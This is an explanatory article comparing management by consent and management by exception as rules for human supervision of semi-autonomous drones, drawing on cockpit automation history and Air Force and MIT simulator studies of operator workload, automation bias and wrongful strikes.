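# Management by consent and management by exception in time-critical drone decisions

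## What the two rules are and where they come from

Management by consent and management by exception are two rules for dividing authority between a partly autonomous machine and its human supervisor. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the supervisor approves. Under management by exception, the machine announces an action and carries it out unless the supervisor vetoes it. Engineers have built one or the other into airliners, missile batteries and drones. For drones, the choice matters most when one operator supervises several vehicles and cannot respond to all of them at once.

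A hypothetical example shows the difference between the two rules. An operator has three small multirotor drones in the air. Drone A is flying at 20 metres per second to photograph a bridge when its sensors detect a crane across its route, about 500 metres ahead. Within a second, its software plans a detour to the right. Meanwhile, the operator is typing in a new landing site for drone B.

Under management by consent, a request to approve the detour appears on her screen at second 1, and drone A keeps flying towards the crane. At second 12 she finishes with drone B and reads the request. She spends six seconds checking the detour against the map, approves it at second 18, and drone A turns. If she had not approved it by second 20, the software would have stopped drone A in a hover at a safe distance from the crane. If drone B had kept her busy until second 40, drone A would have hovered for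 26 seconds, draining its battery, until she approved the detour at second 46.

Under management by exception, the message at second 1 says that drone A will turn right in 15 seconds unless the operator presses the cancel button beside the message. She looks up at second 12, with four seconds left, but her check takes six, so drone A turns at second 16, before she has decided. If she instead stays busy until second 40, drone A is already 24 seconds into a detour she has never checked. The detour may be fine, or it may cross a school playground missing from the drone's map, in which case she would have vetoed it.

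The operator in both versions exercises supervisory control, which means she gives a computer goals, monitors it and steps in at intervals instead of steering by hand. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) divides this work into a cycle of planning the task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring it, intervening when the plan has run out or the computer needs help, and learning from the result. One person can attend to other vehicles during the gaps in this cycle.

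The detour is the proposal, the action that the automation chooses and presents to the operator under either rule. The 15 seconds between the announcement and the turn are the veto window. The default action is what the vehicle does if the operator has not answered when the time runs out, which is to hover in the consent version and take the detour in the exception version. The 26 seconds of hovering are wait time, the time a vehicle spends in a degraded state because it needs the operator's attention.

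### Two steps on a ten-step scale

Both rules appear, though not by name, on the best-known scale of levels of automation, which runs from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything and need not report it. The scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. The scale's wording varies between publications. The table follows the version in Dekker and Woods's *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, which is adapted from Sheridan's writings. Levels 5 and 6 are quoted and the rest are paraphrased.

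| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human does it all |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 (consent) | "executes that suggestion if the supervisor approves" |
| 6 (exception) | "allows the supervisor a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the supervisor |
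| 8 | Acts, and informs the supervisor only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the supervisor |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the supervisor |

An operator who answers every message promptly would hardly notice whether level 5 or level 6 was in force, because the two differ mainly in what happens when she does not answer.

A level describes how a machine handles one decision, so a drone can have different levels for different decisions. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan adopt a refinement by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues that divides most tasks into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level. Under both rules, the drone in the crane example detects the obstacle and plots the detour without asking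 permission. Consent and exception apply only to the step between choosing an action and carrying it out.

Dekker and Woods's more basic complaint is that the scale sorts machines by how far a supervisor can intervene but leaves out how she should decide whether and when to intervene, and when to back off. They think much of the literature on supervisory control has the same omission.

### From the factory to the cockpit to the drone

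The word "exception" came into the field from business management. Dekker and Woods trace the idea to writers on industrial management such as Towne in 1886 and Frederick Taylor in 1911. Taylor wanted an assistant to go through all the reports before they reached the manager and mark the departures from past averages, good and bad, so that the manager could understand the state of the business in a few minutes. In the mid-1970s, research on human-machine systems took up the idea, with a computer replacing the assistant. In this older sense, the manager leaves alone whatever is going well, and nobody announces an action or starts a countdown.

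The two terms come from Charles Billings's work on airliner cockpits at NASA's Ames Research Center. Billings wrote *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) in response to a run of accidents and incidents involving the interaction between crews and their automation, at a time when the overall accident rate was level or falling. He set out a continuum of roles for the pilot, from direct manual control through several kinds of assistance to fully autonomous operation. One of these roles is management by delegation, in which the autopilot carries out tactical instructions from the pilot, such as a heading or an altitude. Management by consent and management by exception come next, followed by autonomous operation, which requires no attention from the pilots.

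Under Billings's management by consent, the automation receives goals and then works by itself, but it needs the pilot's consent before it begins each successive phase of flight or certain critical procedures. His example was the Airbus A320, which would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. He knew of no earlier aircraft that had used this principle. He thought consent kept pilots aware of what the system was about to do, but he warned that it had to be informed and that nobody yet knew how to stop it from becoming "perfunctory".

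His example of management by exception was the flight management system, the computer that navigates a modern airliner. It could fly an entire mission from its programmed instructions unless the pilots changed its goals. Pilots did so fairly often, mostly when air traffic control altered their route during the descent.

Billings wrote that one could argue even the yaw damper of an older airliner (a device that continuously corrects small swings of the nose) works by consent, since the pilots can switch it off. Under that broad meaning, almost any machine with an off switch would qualify, and management by consent would be indistinguishable from management by exception. Researchers who compare the two rules need the narrower meaning, in which the operator approves a particular action before it happens.

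It was a short step from cockpits to drones. Billings remarked that remotely piloted vehicles were not fully autonomous either, since control had only moved to a ground station or another aircraft. Researchers used the two names in simulations of remotely operated vehicles, and in an early one operators did best under consent. Mitchell and colleagues then used "management-by-exception" for the highest of four levels of automation in a study of one person supervising four simulated drones. Cummings and colleagues applied both names to the American Patriot air-defence missile system. They call its semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, management by consent. They call its automatic mode, in which the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, management by exception.

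### What "exception" and "consent" can each mean

Patriot's automatic mode and Billings's flight management system are both called management by exception, but they give the human quite different powers. Patriot's operator learns of a specific action before it happens and has a fixed countdown to stop it. A flight management system acts immediately, and the pilot can countermand what it is already doing at any time. On the ten-step scale, the countdown is level 6. Acting immediately is closer to level 7, except that the pilot can also reverse the action.

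The hydraulic controller on the MD-11 airliner is an example of automation that acts immediately. When it detected that one system was low on fluid, it switched off that system's two pumps, lit an alert and displayed the consequences for the rest of the flight. Billings classed this as autonomous operation, though the pilots could still take over any system manually. He asked whether a machine should reconfigure itself this way without their consent.

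A right to countermand an action is less useful if the action cannot be undone. An operator who dislikes drone A's detour can turn the drone around, losing some seconds and some battery, but she cannot call back a parcel it has dropped. Douglas, the manufacturer of the MD-11, similarly chose not to fully automate any task with an irreversible effect on the aircraft's ability to complete its mission. If an action is irreversible, the operator can stop it only before the countdown ends.

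Air traffic control research uses "management by exception" more loosely. Dekker and Woods studied a planned system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. They took working controllers, pilots and dispatchers through invented future incidents and found that controllers faced a double bind, because stepping in early was hard to justify and stepping in late meant taking over a situation that was already deteriorating. The controllers had no proposal to review, so they had to notice for themselves that something needed stopping. A drone that announces its detour spares the operator part of that work by saying what it will do and when it will start.

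Consent has variants too. A request can stay open until the operator deals with it, as in the crane example, where drone A would hover for as long as its battery lasted. The designer can instead set a time limit, after which an unanswered proposal lapses and the vehicle does something else, such as hovering, flying home or sending a fresh request. The limit is there because proposals go out of date. The software worked out the detour from drone A's position and surroundings at second 1, and an approval at second 300 might send the drone along a path that something else now blocks.

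An expiring consent request and a veto window can look almost the same on a screen, since each shows an action, a button and a countdown. When the countdown ends, the consent request lapses, but with a veto window, the action begins. An operator who mistakes a veto window for a consent request will ignore a bad proposal, expecting it to lapse, and the drone will carry it out. Researchers call this a mode error, which means acting on a false belief about the automation's current setting. Aircrews were making mode errors before the problem arose with drones. Billings cites an Aeromexico DC-10 that stalled at high altitude after leaving Frankfurt because its pilots were confused about which mode the automation was in.

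British defence researchers tried to make the terms explicit in their PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks) scale. They developed it for the Cognitive Cockpit, a research project on automation that would take on more work as the pilot's load rose. PACT has fewer levels than Sheridan and Verplank's scale and words each one as a contract between pilot and machine. At the "in support" level, which is management by consent, the computer gives advice and acts on it if the pilot authorises the action. At the next level up, "direct support", which is management by exception, the computer acts unless the pilot revokes the action. The pilot can agree the terms for each kind of task before the flight and so need not settle them during an emergency.

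### Why the deadline matters

A decision is time-critical when the action loses its value after a deadline. Without a deadline, the choice of rule matters much less, because an operator with unlimited time would approve the good proposals under consent or veto the bad ones under exception, so the same actions would result.

In the crane example, the operator needed 17 seconds to answer, from the message at second 1 to her decision at second 18. Drone A could fly on for 19 seconds before it had to stop. Her answer came in time under consent but would have come two seconds too late for the 15-second veto window. A 19-second window would have let her judge the detour under either rule without making the drone hover. If her answer takes longer than 19 seconds, the two rules lead to different results whatever the length of the window, and the drone either waits or turns without her.

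Some deadlines are gradual, as when drone A uses a little battery each second it hovers and a late approval is still useful. Others are abrupt, such as the moment two aircraft collide. Mitchell and colleagues studied drones that had to attack a list of targets at set times, and they include missed attack times among the problems that waiting for a human can cause.

An operator can also run out of time to stop an action. Mitchell and colleagues describe an officer who coordinates a warship's air defence while identifying unknown aircraft, issuing warnings and directing friendly fighters. They write that an overloaded officer could send the fighters their orders too late to prevent an attack on the ship, or miss the chance to call off a weapon heading for a commercial airliner.

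## The case for waiting for approval

Under management by consent, an overloaded officer may approve a launch too late, but the system cannot launch a missile at an airliner just because she did not respond. Supporters also expect operators to know what their vehicles are about to do, it to be clear who is responsible, and bad advice from the computer to do less damage.

### Knowledge and responsibility

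The claim about knowledge depends on how people watch machines. According to Olson's 2001 review, *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, pilots in highly automated cockpits no longer scan all the instruments. They check particular readings to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, so they tend to miss anything unexpected it does.

Olson describes how some flight management computers delete all the altitude restrictions stored for the descent when a pilot enters a different landing runway. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old restrictions useless. If air traffic control has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, however, the restrictions still apply, and pilots often do not notice that they are gone. The computer has no way to distinguish the two kinds of change, so a request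 to approve the deletion would let the pilot, who knows which one it is, decide before the restrictions disappear. A drone's software has a similar limitation when its map lacks a school playground that the operator knows about.

The argument about responsibility starts from what Olson calls the responsibility-authority double bind, in which an operator must answer for how a system behaves but cannot take all the actions needed to control it. Olson writes that people can lack authority even when nothing physically stops them from overriding the machine, because doing so may take more effort than they can manage. A veto window can have the same effect. The operator in the crane example had a cancel button but only four seconds left for a check that took six. It would be odd to hold her responsible for the detour just because she did not cancel it. Under consent, drone A would have turned only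 after she agreed.

But that agreement means little if she cannot judge the proposal. Olson describes a study in which pilots often followed risky suggestions from a complex flight-planning aid when it did not account for where hazardous weather was heading. In his view, a pilot loses authority to an aid whose reasoning is too complicated for the pilot to assess. Consent makes it easy to establish who approved an action, but that approval is a poor basis for blame if she could not evaluate the proposal.

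Olson and Sarter (2000), in *Automation Management Strategies*, surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. Automation had surprised 78.2% of them, and substantial numbers said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both.

The pilots' preference shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when a task was not critical. Someone supervising four drones will often have little time and a high workload, so the survey supports consent for drones less than its main result suggests. The survey also measured what pilots like, and people do not always perform best with the arrangement they like.

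### What an unanswered mistake costs

Suppose the software's proposals are right 95% of the time and the operator leaves 100 typical proposals unanswered. Under management by exception, the vehicles carry out all 100, of which 95 are good and five are bad. Under management by consent, they carry out none, which avoids the five bad actions but loses the 95 good ones. Consent therefore does less harm overall only if one bad action does more than 19 times as much harm as the loss of one good action.

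If software is right a fraction *r* of the time, the break-even ratio is *r*/(1 − *r*), which is 3 for software that is right 75% of the time and 49 at 98%. The argument for consent is strongest when the software is unreliable or when its mistakes do lasting damage, as when it releases a parcel or weapon over the wrong place. The argument is weaker for a routine detour. This calculation assumes that an unanswered proposal is lost for good. If the operator can approve it a minute later with little harm, consent looks better.

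This reasoning covers only proposals that nobody answers. Whether consent also helps operators with the proposals they do answer is a question for experiments.

### The Air Force simulations

Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper compared the two rules in a simulation for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, published in 2002 as *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Twelve participants operated one, two or four simulated drones in a target-acquisition task, under manual control, consent or exception. The decision aid was either always correct or correct 95% of the time.

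Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, summarise a result in which management by consent had clear performance advantages over both manual control and management by exception. Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007) review research on one person controlling several vehicles in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. Consent appeared to produce the best performance scores with up to four drones. It also produced the most trust in the automation and the best ratings of situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next). When the aid became less reliable, trust fell as the number of drones rose, but it improved when operators took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

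Manual control involves operators most, so it should have beaten consent if operators did well simply because they were involved. It did not, which fits the narrower claim that operators do best when the software works out the action and a person checks it. However, the sample was only twelve people, and ratings of trust and awareness measure what people felt, which may differ from what they knew.

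The laboratory's next experiments did not repeat the result. Ruff, Guilfoos, Calhoun and colleagues (2004), in *Exploring Automation Issues in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, ran two studies with 16 participants each. Operators had two main kinds of proposal to deal with:

- **Images.** As a drone passed a target, its camera took pictures, and the software drew red boxes around suspected hostile targets. The operator checked that the boxes enclosed real targets, corrected them if necessary, and accepted or rejected the image.
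- **Routes.** When a new target or threat appeared, the software suggested a different route. The operator accepted it unless it crossed another threat or another drone's path.

During each 16-minute mission, participants also had to respond to two unidentified aircraft, their highest priority, and to a panel of status lights, their lowest.

In the first study, participants working under management by exception had 40 seconds to veto the software's decision on an image and 15 seconds on a route. The software was right 75% of the time in the low-reliability condition. In the high-reliability condition, it was right about 98% of the time on images and always on routes. With four drones, participants worked more slowly than with two, and they rated the missions as harder and the system as less trustworthy. With the less reliable software, they got through fewer images, made more errors and trusted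 the system less. The choice between consent and exception made little difference, and the small differences did not consistently favour either rule.

The researchers attributed this to how quickly participants answered. Participants took about 12 of the 40 seconds allowed for each image under both rules, and under management by exception they usually answered before the software could act. Because so few proposals went unanswered, the study provides little evidence about which rule is better.

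In the second study, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues therefore compared the original veto windows, 40 seconds for images and 15 for routes, with shorter ones of 15 and 10 seconds. They also made the route decision harder by requiring the operator to read two fuel levels and a resource level and apply a formula to them. All the missions used four drones.

Participants still answered most proposals themselves. They averaged 11.7 seconds for an image and 7.2 for a route, less than even the short windows allowed. Only 1% of image decisions went through automatically with the long window, but 12.4% did with the short one, or about eight of the 66 images in each mission. If those eight were typical, the less reliable software would have been wrong about two of them. Under management by consent, it would not have acted on those two without approval.

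The study again found no significant difference between the rules in performance or in participants' ratings, except in how the time limit affected them. Under consent, participants rated their workload about the same with either time limit. Under exception, they rated the task as more work and more difficult with the shorter limit, and they dealt with images faster. The researchers suggest that people hurried because the software would otherwise act, perhaps wrongly. Part of the speed-up may be a measurement effect, since a 15-second cut-off removes the slowest answers from the average. The cut-off does not explain the ratings as easily. The researchers had expected exception to reduce workload, but it seemed to increase it.

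Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite the 2002 and 2004 papers as evidence that consent is superior. The 2004 results do not show that, but they do suggest that exception saves little effort when operators insist on checking everything before time runs out. The missions lasted sixteen minutes, which is short compared with a working shift, and Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues warn that people might leave more to the automation on longer missions, once their attention flags.

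### Approving out of habit

Consent protects people from a bad proposal only if the operator reads it. The review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describes a system that Dunlap and colleagues (2006) built for controlling several unmanned combat aircraft by consent. The aircraft proposed a plan, which could include target assignments and routes to the targets, and the operator could accept it, reject it or submit an alternative. The developers tested teams of four, six and eight aircraft in increasingly complex environments and limited their final design to four.

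In one of their experiments, operators grew used to accepting the proposals, which were usually correct. As a result, the aircraft killed more non-targets under the higher levels of automation. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's proposal without checking it adequately. Billings had warned that consent could become perfunctory in this way. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) describes a simulator experiment in which airline pilots also missed conflicts in proposals they were asked to approve.

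These results weaken the claim that approval keeps operators informed, since a person can press "accept" hundreds of times without learning much. They do less to weaken the case for consent over exception. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues argue that operators are more prone to automation bias under exception, and they call that rule potentially dangerous in military command, where situations are highly uncertain. An operator who has stopped checking will let a bad proposal through under either rule. But consent requires her to press a button, which helps to the extent that it makes her look at the proposal, and the system does not act if she is busy elsewhere.

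### Approvals pile up

The main objection to consent is that the operator must respond to every action a vehicle proposes, so requests increase with the number of vehicles while the operator's time stays the same. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues accept that consent performed best in the 2002 simulation, but they warn that it could overload an operator with many drones, and that in other research performance under consent dropped dramatically as workload rose.

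The 2004 missions show how quickly this can happen. With two drones, an operator received 34 images and 16 routes in 16 minutes, or one proposal about every 19 seconds. With four drones, she received 66 images and 16 routes, or a proposal about every 12 seconds. If the images kept increasing at the same rate, eight drones would produce a proposal about every six and a half seconds. Participants in the second study took longer than that, on average, to deal with either an image or a route. Their times may include some waiting in the queue, so the point of overload is uncertain, but eight drones would probably be past it or close to it.

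Other research also finds that one operator can control only a few vehicles when each requires a lot of work. Porat and colleagues found that a highly experienced military drone operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones when monitoring their health, but could control only up to three when the job included managing the mission and cameras. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, found that accounting for the time vehicles spend waiting for their operator cut the predicted number by up to 67%, and by 36% even under management by exception.

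Supporters of consent can reply that an operator who checks every proposal before its window closes does the same work under exception as under consent, but with a deadline. Exception saves her effort only if she lets some actions go ahead unchecked, and that saving has to be weighed against any mistakes among those actions. The second study of 2004 supports this reply, at least for short missions with four drones. It does not settle the matter, since some proposals may be so reliable, or so minor, that checking them wastes the operator's time. Cummings's group at MIT also found that exception could improve performance in scheduling and carrying out the tasks of several drones.

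A designer can also keep consent but ask for it less often. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues divide the control of a drone into three nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft stable, the next guides it along a route that avoids threats and no-fly zones, and the outermost manages the mission and its sensors or weapons. In one experiment, operators who dealt only with the outermost loop controlled up to 12 Tomahawk missiles. The result is not specific to consent, but it suggests that an operator who approves missions can handle many more vehicles than one who approves every turn. Dunlap and colleagues partly take this approach with plans that could combine targets and routes. However, a larger proposal takes longer to check, and errors in it are easier to miss.

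Another solution is to give each operator fewer vehicles, as Dunlap and colleagues did when they stopped at four. This loses some of the staff savings and extra aircraft that are the reason for having one person run several drones.

Neither solution helps much when requests arrive together. Olson describes "clumsy automation" in airliners, which reduces the pilots' work when they have little to do and adds to it during the busy departure and arrival. Consent could do the same to a drone operator. Suppose a storm front makes four drones propose detours at the same moment. As in the crane example, each check takes six seconds and each drone can fly on for 19 seconds before it must stop. Under consent, the operator approves the fourth detour after 24 seconds, so the fourth drone hovers for five seconds. Under exception with a 15-second window, she has checked two detours and is halfway through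 the third when the window closes, so two drones turn without her decision. For multirotors, a five-second hover is worth accepting so that the operator can check every detour. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so it would need somewhere safe to circle while it waited.

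## The case for acting unless vetoed

Circling until the operator is free helps only if the drone can still act afterwards. Suppose a delivery drone has a landing pad to itself from 14:05 to 14:07, between two other arrivals. At 14:04 its software proposes to land, but the operator is busy with another aircraft until 14:08. Under management by consent, the drone misses its slot and carries the parcel home. Under management by exception, it announces the landing, receives no veto and delivers the parcel on time.

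Supporters of management by exception also expect it to help operators use their attention better. An operator who does not have to approve every ordinary landing can look for landings that are about to go wrong.

### When the choice of rule makes a difference

The break-even ratio shows when exception does less harm than consent on unanswered proposals. How much the choice of rule matters also depends on how often the operator fails to answer in time. Let *q* be the share of proposals she leaves unanswered, *r* the share that are right, *B* the loss when the vehicle misses a good action and *H* the harm when it carries out a bad one. The average advantage of exception per proposal is then:

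*q* × [*rB* − (1 − *r*)*H*]

Suppose the landing software is right 95% of the time, a missed slot wastes 20 minutes, and a bad landing takes an hour to repair. When the operator misses a proposal, management by exception saves an average of 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 60 = 16 minutes compared with management by consent. If she misses 30% of proposals, exception saves 4.8 minutes per proposal on average. If she misses only 1%, it saves about ten seconds, and the choice of rule hardly matters. If mistakes are serious or frequent enough to make the average saving negative, exception wastes time, and it wastes more when a busier operator misses more proposals.

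The formula assumes that she is equally good under both rules at handling the proposals she answers. This may favor management by exception, since the Air Force participants felt more hurried under it when the veto window was short.

The argument about attention depends on how queues behave. Mitchell and colleagues treat the operator as a single server working through a queue of tasks, and they predict that a small change in the time each vehicle takes can have a much larger effect on the queue. In the simplest textbook model, the average wait before a task is started is the average task time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the fraction of time the operator is busy. With six-second tasks, the average wait is 54 seconds if she is busy 90% of the time and nine seconds if she is busy 60% of the time, so cutting her work by a third cuts the wait to a sixth.

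The operator gets that benefit only if she leaves the routine actions alone. In the Air Force experiments, participants mostly kept checking them.

Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a Predator drone that waited too long and crashed in Bosnia in 1999 after ice built up on it. They attribute the crash to the extra work the ice gave the crew, and believe automatic flight control would have prevented it. The example supports giving an overloaded crew more automation, but it does not show that a veto window is the right kind.

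A designer could instead slow the vehicle down whenever the operator is overloaded. Mitchell and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilson and Russell that did this in a simulated strike task, and participants hit more targets and missed fewer weapon release points. But Mitchell and colleagues object that a drone with a fixed deadline often cannot slow down.

### The MIT experiment

In a study sponsored by Boeing, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan built a simulator to test how automation affects one person supervising several drones. Each participant had 30 minutes to destroy 19 enemy air-defence targets with four drones. The simulation ran about four times as fast as a real strike.

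Every target had a 10-second window for arming the weapon, followed by a 20-second window for firing it. In most versions of the simulator, a drone that reached its target circled until the operator ordered it to arm and then to fire. If she missed the windows, she lost the target, and the drone kept circling until she sent it elsewhere. Nineteen targets required about 38 orders, or one every 47 seconds. In between, she had to steer the drones around threats and answer commanders' questions in a chat window.

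The researchers compared four levels of automation, which they called manual, passive, active and super active.

| Condition | Level on the ten-step scale | Help with the schedule | Who arms and fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | A table of times | The operator |
| Passive | 2 | A colour-coded timeline for each drone | The operator |
| Active | 4 | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and suggestions for postponing targets | The operator |
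| Super active (exception) | 6 | The timeline | The drone, unless the operator vetoes it |

In the exception condition, a box appeared beside the drone's timeline up to 30 seconds before the drone armed or fired. The box showed the target, the action and a countdown, and let the operator cancel the action.

Twelve people took part, three at each level. Nine were Air Force officers or members of the reserve officer training corps, and nine had flown aircraft. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant completed a calm session with seven replanning events and a busy one with 13. These events included new targets, new threat areas, failures that forced a drone to return to base, and orders calling off a target. In the busy session, two or three could arrive within a minute.

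The researchers scored each session out of 1,000. Participants earned points for destroying targets and photographing the damage, and lost points for enemy hits on their drones, late returns and strikes on targets that their commanders had called off.

### Scores and waiting times

The number of replanning events affected the scores more clearly than the level of automation did. Scores were lower in the busy session (p = 0.001), but the difference between levels of automation (p = 0.076) was above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if chance alone were at work.

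In the busy session, participants in the exception condition scored significantly higher than those in the active condition (p = 0.032), but not significantly higher than those in the manual or passive conditions. In the calm session, the level of automation made no significant difference.

This pattern fits the formula, because there were few misses for management by exception to prevent in the calm session. Averaged over the 19 targets, participants failed to destroy about 6% in the calm session and 26% in the busy one, or roughly one target each compared with five. Some of those misses came from bad routes or late arrivals, which automatic firing does not prevent.

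Mitchell and colleagues also measured total wait time, here meaning the time when at least one drone needed the operator's attention. It averaged 346 seconds, almost a fifth of the mission, and was lowest under management by exception. Only the difference from manual control was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.022). The p-values were 0.053 against the active level and 0.078 against the passive one, although the researchers describe exception as significantly better than each of the other levels.

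Part of this advantage comes from how the researchers measured wait time. It included any delay between the opening of an arming window and the start of arming, plus 30 seconds for every missed target. A drone that arms itself on schedule avoids those delays regardless of how well the operator is doing. But most of the waiting in the experiment happened because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them.

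Automatic firing also left all the replanning to the human, and a veto window for firing would not have changed that. In one busy session, a participant became confused about where to send a drone and left it circling over a target for more than seven minutes, so it missed the last three targets on its route.

### Why the experiment did not test consent

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, the journal version of the MIT work, Cummings and Mitchell treat the active level as the closest match to management by consent. They conclude that this form of consent produced the worst performance.

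At the active level, the software looked for periods when several drones would need the operator at once, highlighted them, and suggested postponing a target. To follow that advice, she had to request a delay, which might be refused, and she still had to arm and fire every weapon herself. This was not really management by consent, because the software never held an action ready and carried it out once she approved. The researchers had left out level 5, the consent level, because they thought it too similar to the levels they were testing.

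The active level also had a problem of its own. The chance of getting a delay depended on how far ahead the participant asked:

*P*(approval) = 1 − e^(−*t*/450)

Here *t* is the number of seconds before the deadline. A request had about a 12% chance of success one minute ahead, 49% at five minutes and 86% at 15 minutes. Participants knew that earlier requests were more likely to succeed, but not by how much. Those in the active condition kept asking until the last moment and neglected other drones. The researchers think the highlighting led them to try to perfect the whole schedule when they needed to deal with the next few minutes, and that this result is probably specific to their design. The significant difference in scores therefore shows that management by exception did better than a scheduling aid that distracted its users.

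The passive condition makes a better comparison. It had the same timeline as the exception condition and differed only in who armed and fired. It was also fairly close to consent in practice. The drone flew to its assigned target, reported that it was ready and waited for the operator's order. The main difference from level 5 is that she had to select the drone and give the order herself, instead of pressing "approve" on a request.

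Management by exception did not significantly improve scores compared with the passive condition, but it cut the time drones spent waiting while the operator dealt with them (p = 0.004). Mitchell and colleagues judged that the passive level probably offered the best value overall, because every other level had a major drawback.

### Whether exception freed the operator's attention

The researchers rated how well each participant understood the current situation. Ratings were highest under management by exception, and the differences from the manual and active conditions were significant. The researchers suggest that participants had more time to watch the map because they had fewer buttons to press. Management by exception did not improve how well participants anticipated what would happen next.

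These ratings are weak evidence. Half of the rating for understanding the current situation came from how long drones circled over missed or called-off targets because the operator had not noticed them. Automatic firing shortens that time whether or not she knows what is going on. The two accounts of the experiment also disagree about what the researchers measured. According to the report, they set aside participants' answers to the chat questions because those answers did not agree with the ratings, but the journal article gives the same p-values as results from the chat questions.

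How quickly participants answered those questions is more informative, since someone with attention to spare should answer sooner. Participants in the exception condition were as slow as those under manual control, and both groups were slower than those in the passive and active conditions. Mitchell and colleagues think people who were no longer firing the weapons had to work harder to keep track of events. Participants' ratings of their own workload did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.779).

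Participants in the exception condition made little use of the veto boxes. They correctly stopped a drone from arming or firing on 13 occasions, but used a box for only five of them. In the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's route, which took more steps. The researchers see this as evidence that participants understood the problem and were not clicking boxes by reflex.

The order to call off a target could arrive well before the box appeared, and it required an immediate response. A simpler explanation may be that operators who already knew a strike was wrong had no reason to wait for the countdown. If so, the ability to change the plan early was more useful to these participants than the veto window.

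### The wrongful strikes

The executive summary of the MIT report states that management by exception performed best on several measures but had more catastrophic events, in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. The detailed results give much less support to that warning.

The simulation had eight mistaken strikes on targets that commanders had called off during the mission, one in the calm sessions and seven in the busy ones. Each participant nominally had two opportunities for such a mistake in the calm session and three in the busy one, for a total of 60 across the experiment.

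There were eight wrongful strikes in total. The manual condition had the most, followed by exception, with passive and active tied for the fewest, so exception accounted for at most three. The difference between the levels had a p-value of 0.878, so chance alone would produce differences at least this large almost nine times in ten. But eight strikes among 12 people are far too few to show that exception was as safe as the other levels.

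In the manual condition, a drone could wrongly strike a target that was no longer on the list only if the participant ordered it to arm and fire, whereas in the exception condition the same strike happened if the participant did nothing. Mitchell and colleagues counted both as errors of commission, meaning wrong actions, although the operator's mistake under exception was a failure to act.

They suspect that participants in the exception condition had grown content to leave firing to the computer. They suggest that participants in the manual condition had developed a habitual way of scanning the displays, which made it easy to fire without thinking, and that the order calling off a target usually came shortly before the firing window. Participants who had to give each firing order themselves still destroyed called-off targets, which is evidence against relying on a human order as a safeguard.

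The scoring also penalized these mistakes lightly. A wrongful strike lost 45 points, the value of an average target, in a session that offered roughly 1,000 points in total. In the formula, *H* was about equal to *B*, so management by exception would do better whenever more than half of the unanswered firings were right, which is an easy test to pass. If the penalty for a wrongful strike had been 20 times that for a missed target, the software would have needed to be right more than 95% of the time.

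Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that bombing the wrong target is probably much worse than missing a target. Cummings and Mitchell add that management by exception may not be feasible when a mistaken action has very serious consequences, as with weapons, even if operators score higher with it. They think it is better suited to missions such as reconnaissance.

### Varying the number of vehicles

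The MIT researchers kept the number of drones at four, but the choice of rule could matter more with a larger fleet.

Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi (2009), in *Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio*, took up that question by comparing the two rules at several ratios of operators to vehicles. They expected the best ratio to depend on the level of automation. If so, a designer would have to choose the rule and the number of drones per operator together. They also thought future systems might need adaptive automation, which changes its level as conditions change. Wasson had already posed the same question in a 2005 master's thesis, *The Effect of Level of Automation and Operator-to-Vehicle Ratio on Operator Workload*.

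The formula gives a reason to expect such a dependence. An operator with more vehicles leaves more proposals unanswered, which raises *q* and widens the gap between the rules. Whether the wider gap favours management by exception depends on how reliable the software is and how serious its mistakes are.

Under the usual definitions of consent and exception, the computer selects the action either way. Liu and colleagues instead have the operator select the task under consent and the computer select it under exception. Comparing the two rules under their definitions would therefore mix the effect of choosing an action with the effect of approving one.

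### Why the simulator studies disagree

Consent performed better than exception in the Air Force laboratory's 2002 simulation, its 2004 experiments showed little difference, and the MIT researchers recorded their best scores under exception. The studies differ in so many ways that these results need not contradict each other. For example, only the Air Force researchers compared consent itself with exception.

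The participants were also under different kinds of pressure. In the Air Force experiments of 2004, participants answered most proposals before the software could act, so the choice between the two rules could make little difference. In the busy session of the MIT experiment, participants lost about a quarter of their targets, which left much more room for automation to help.

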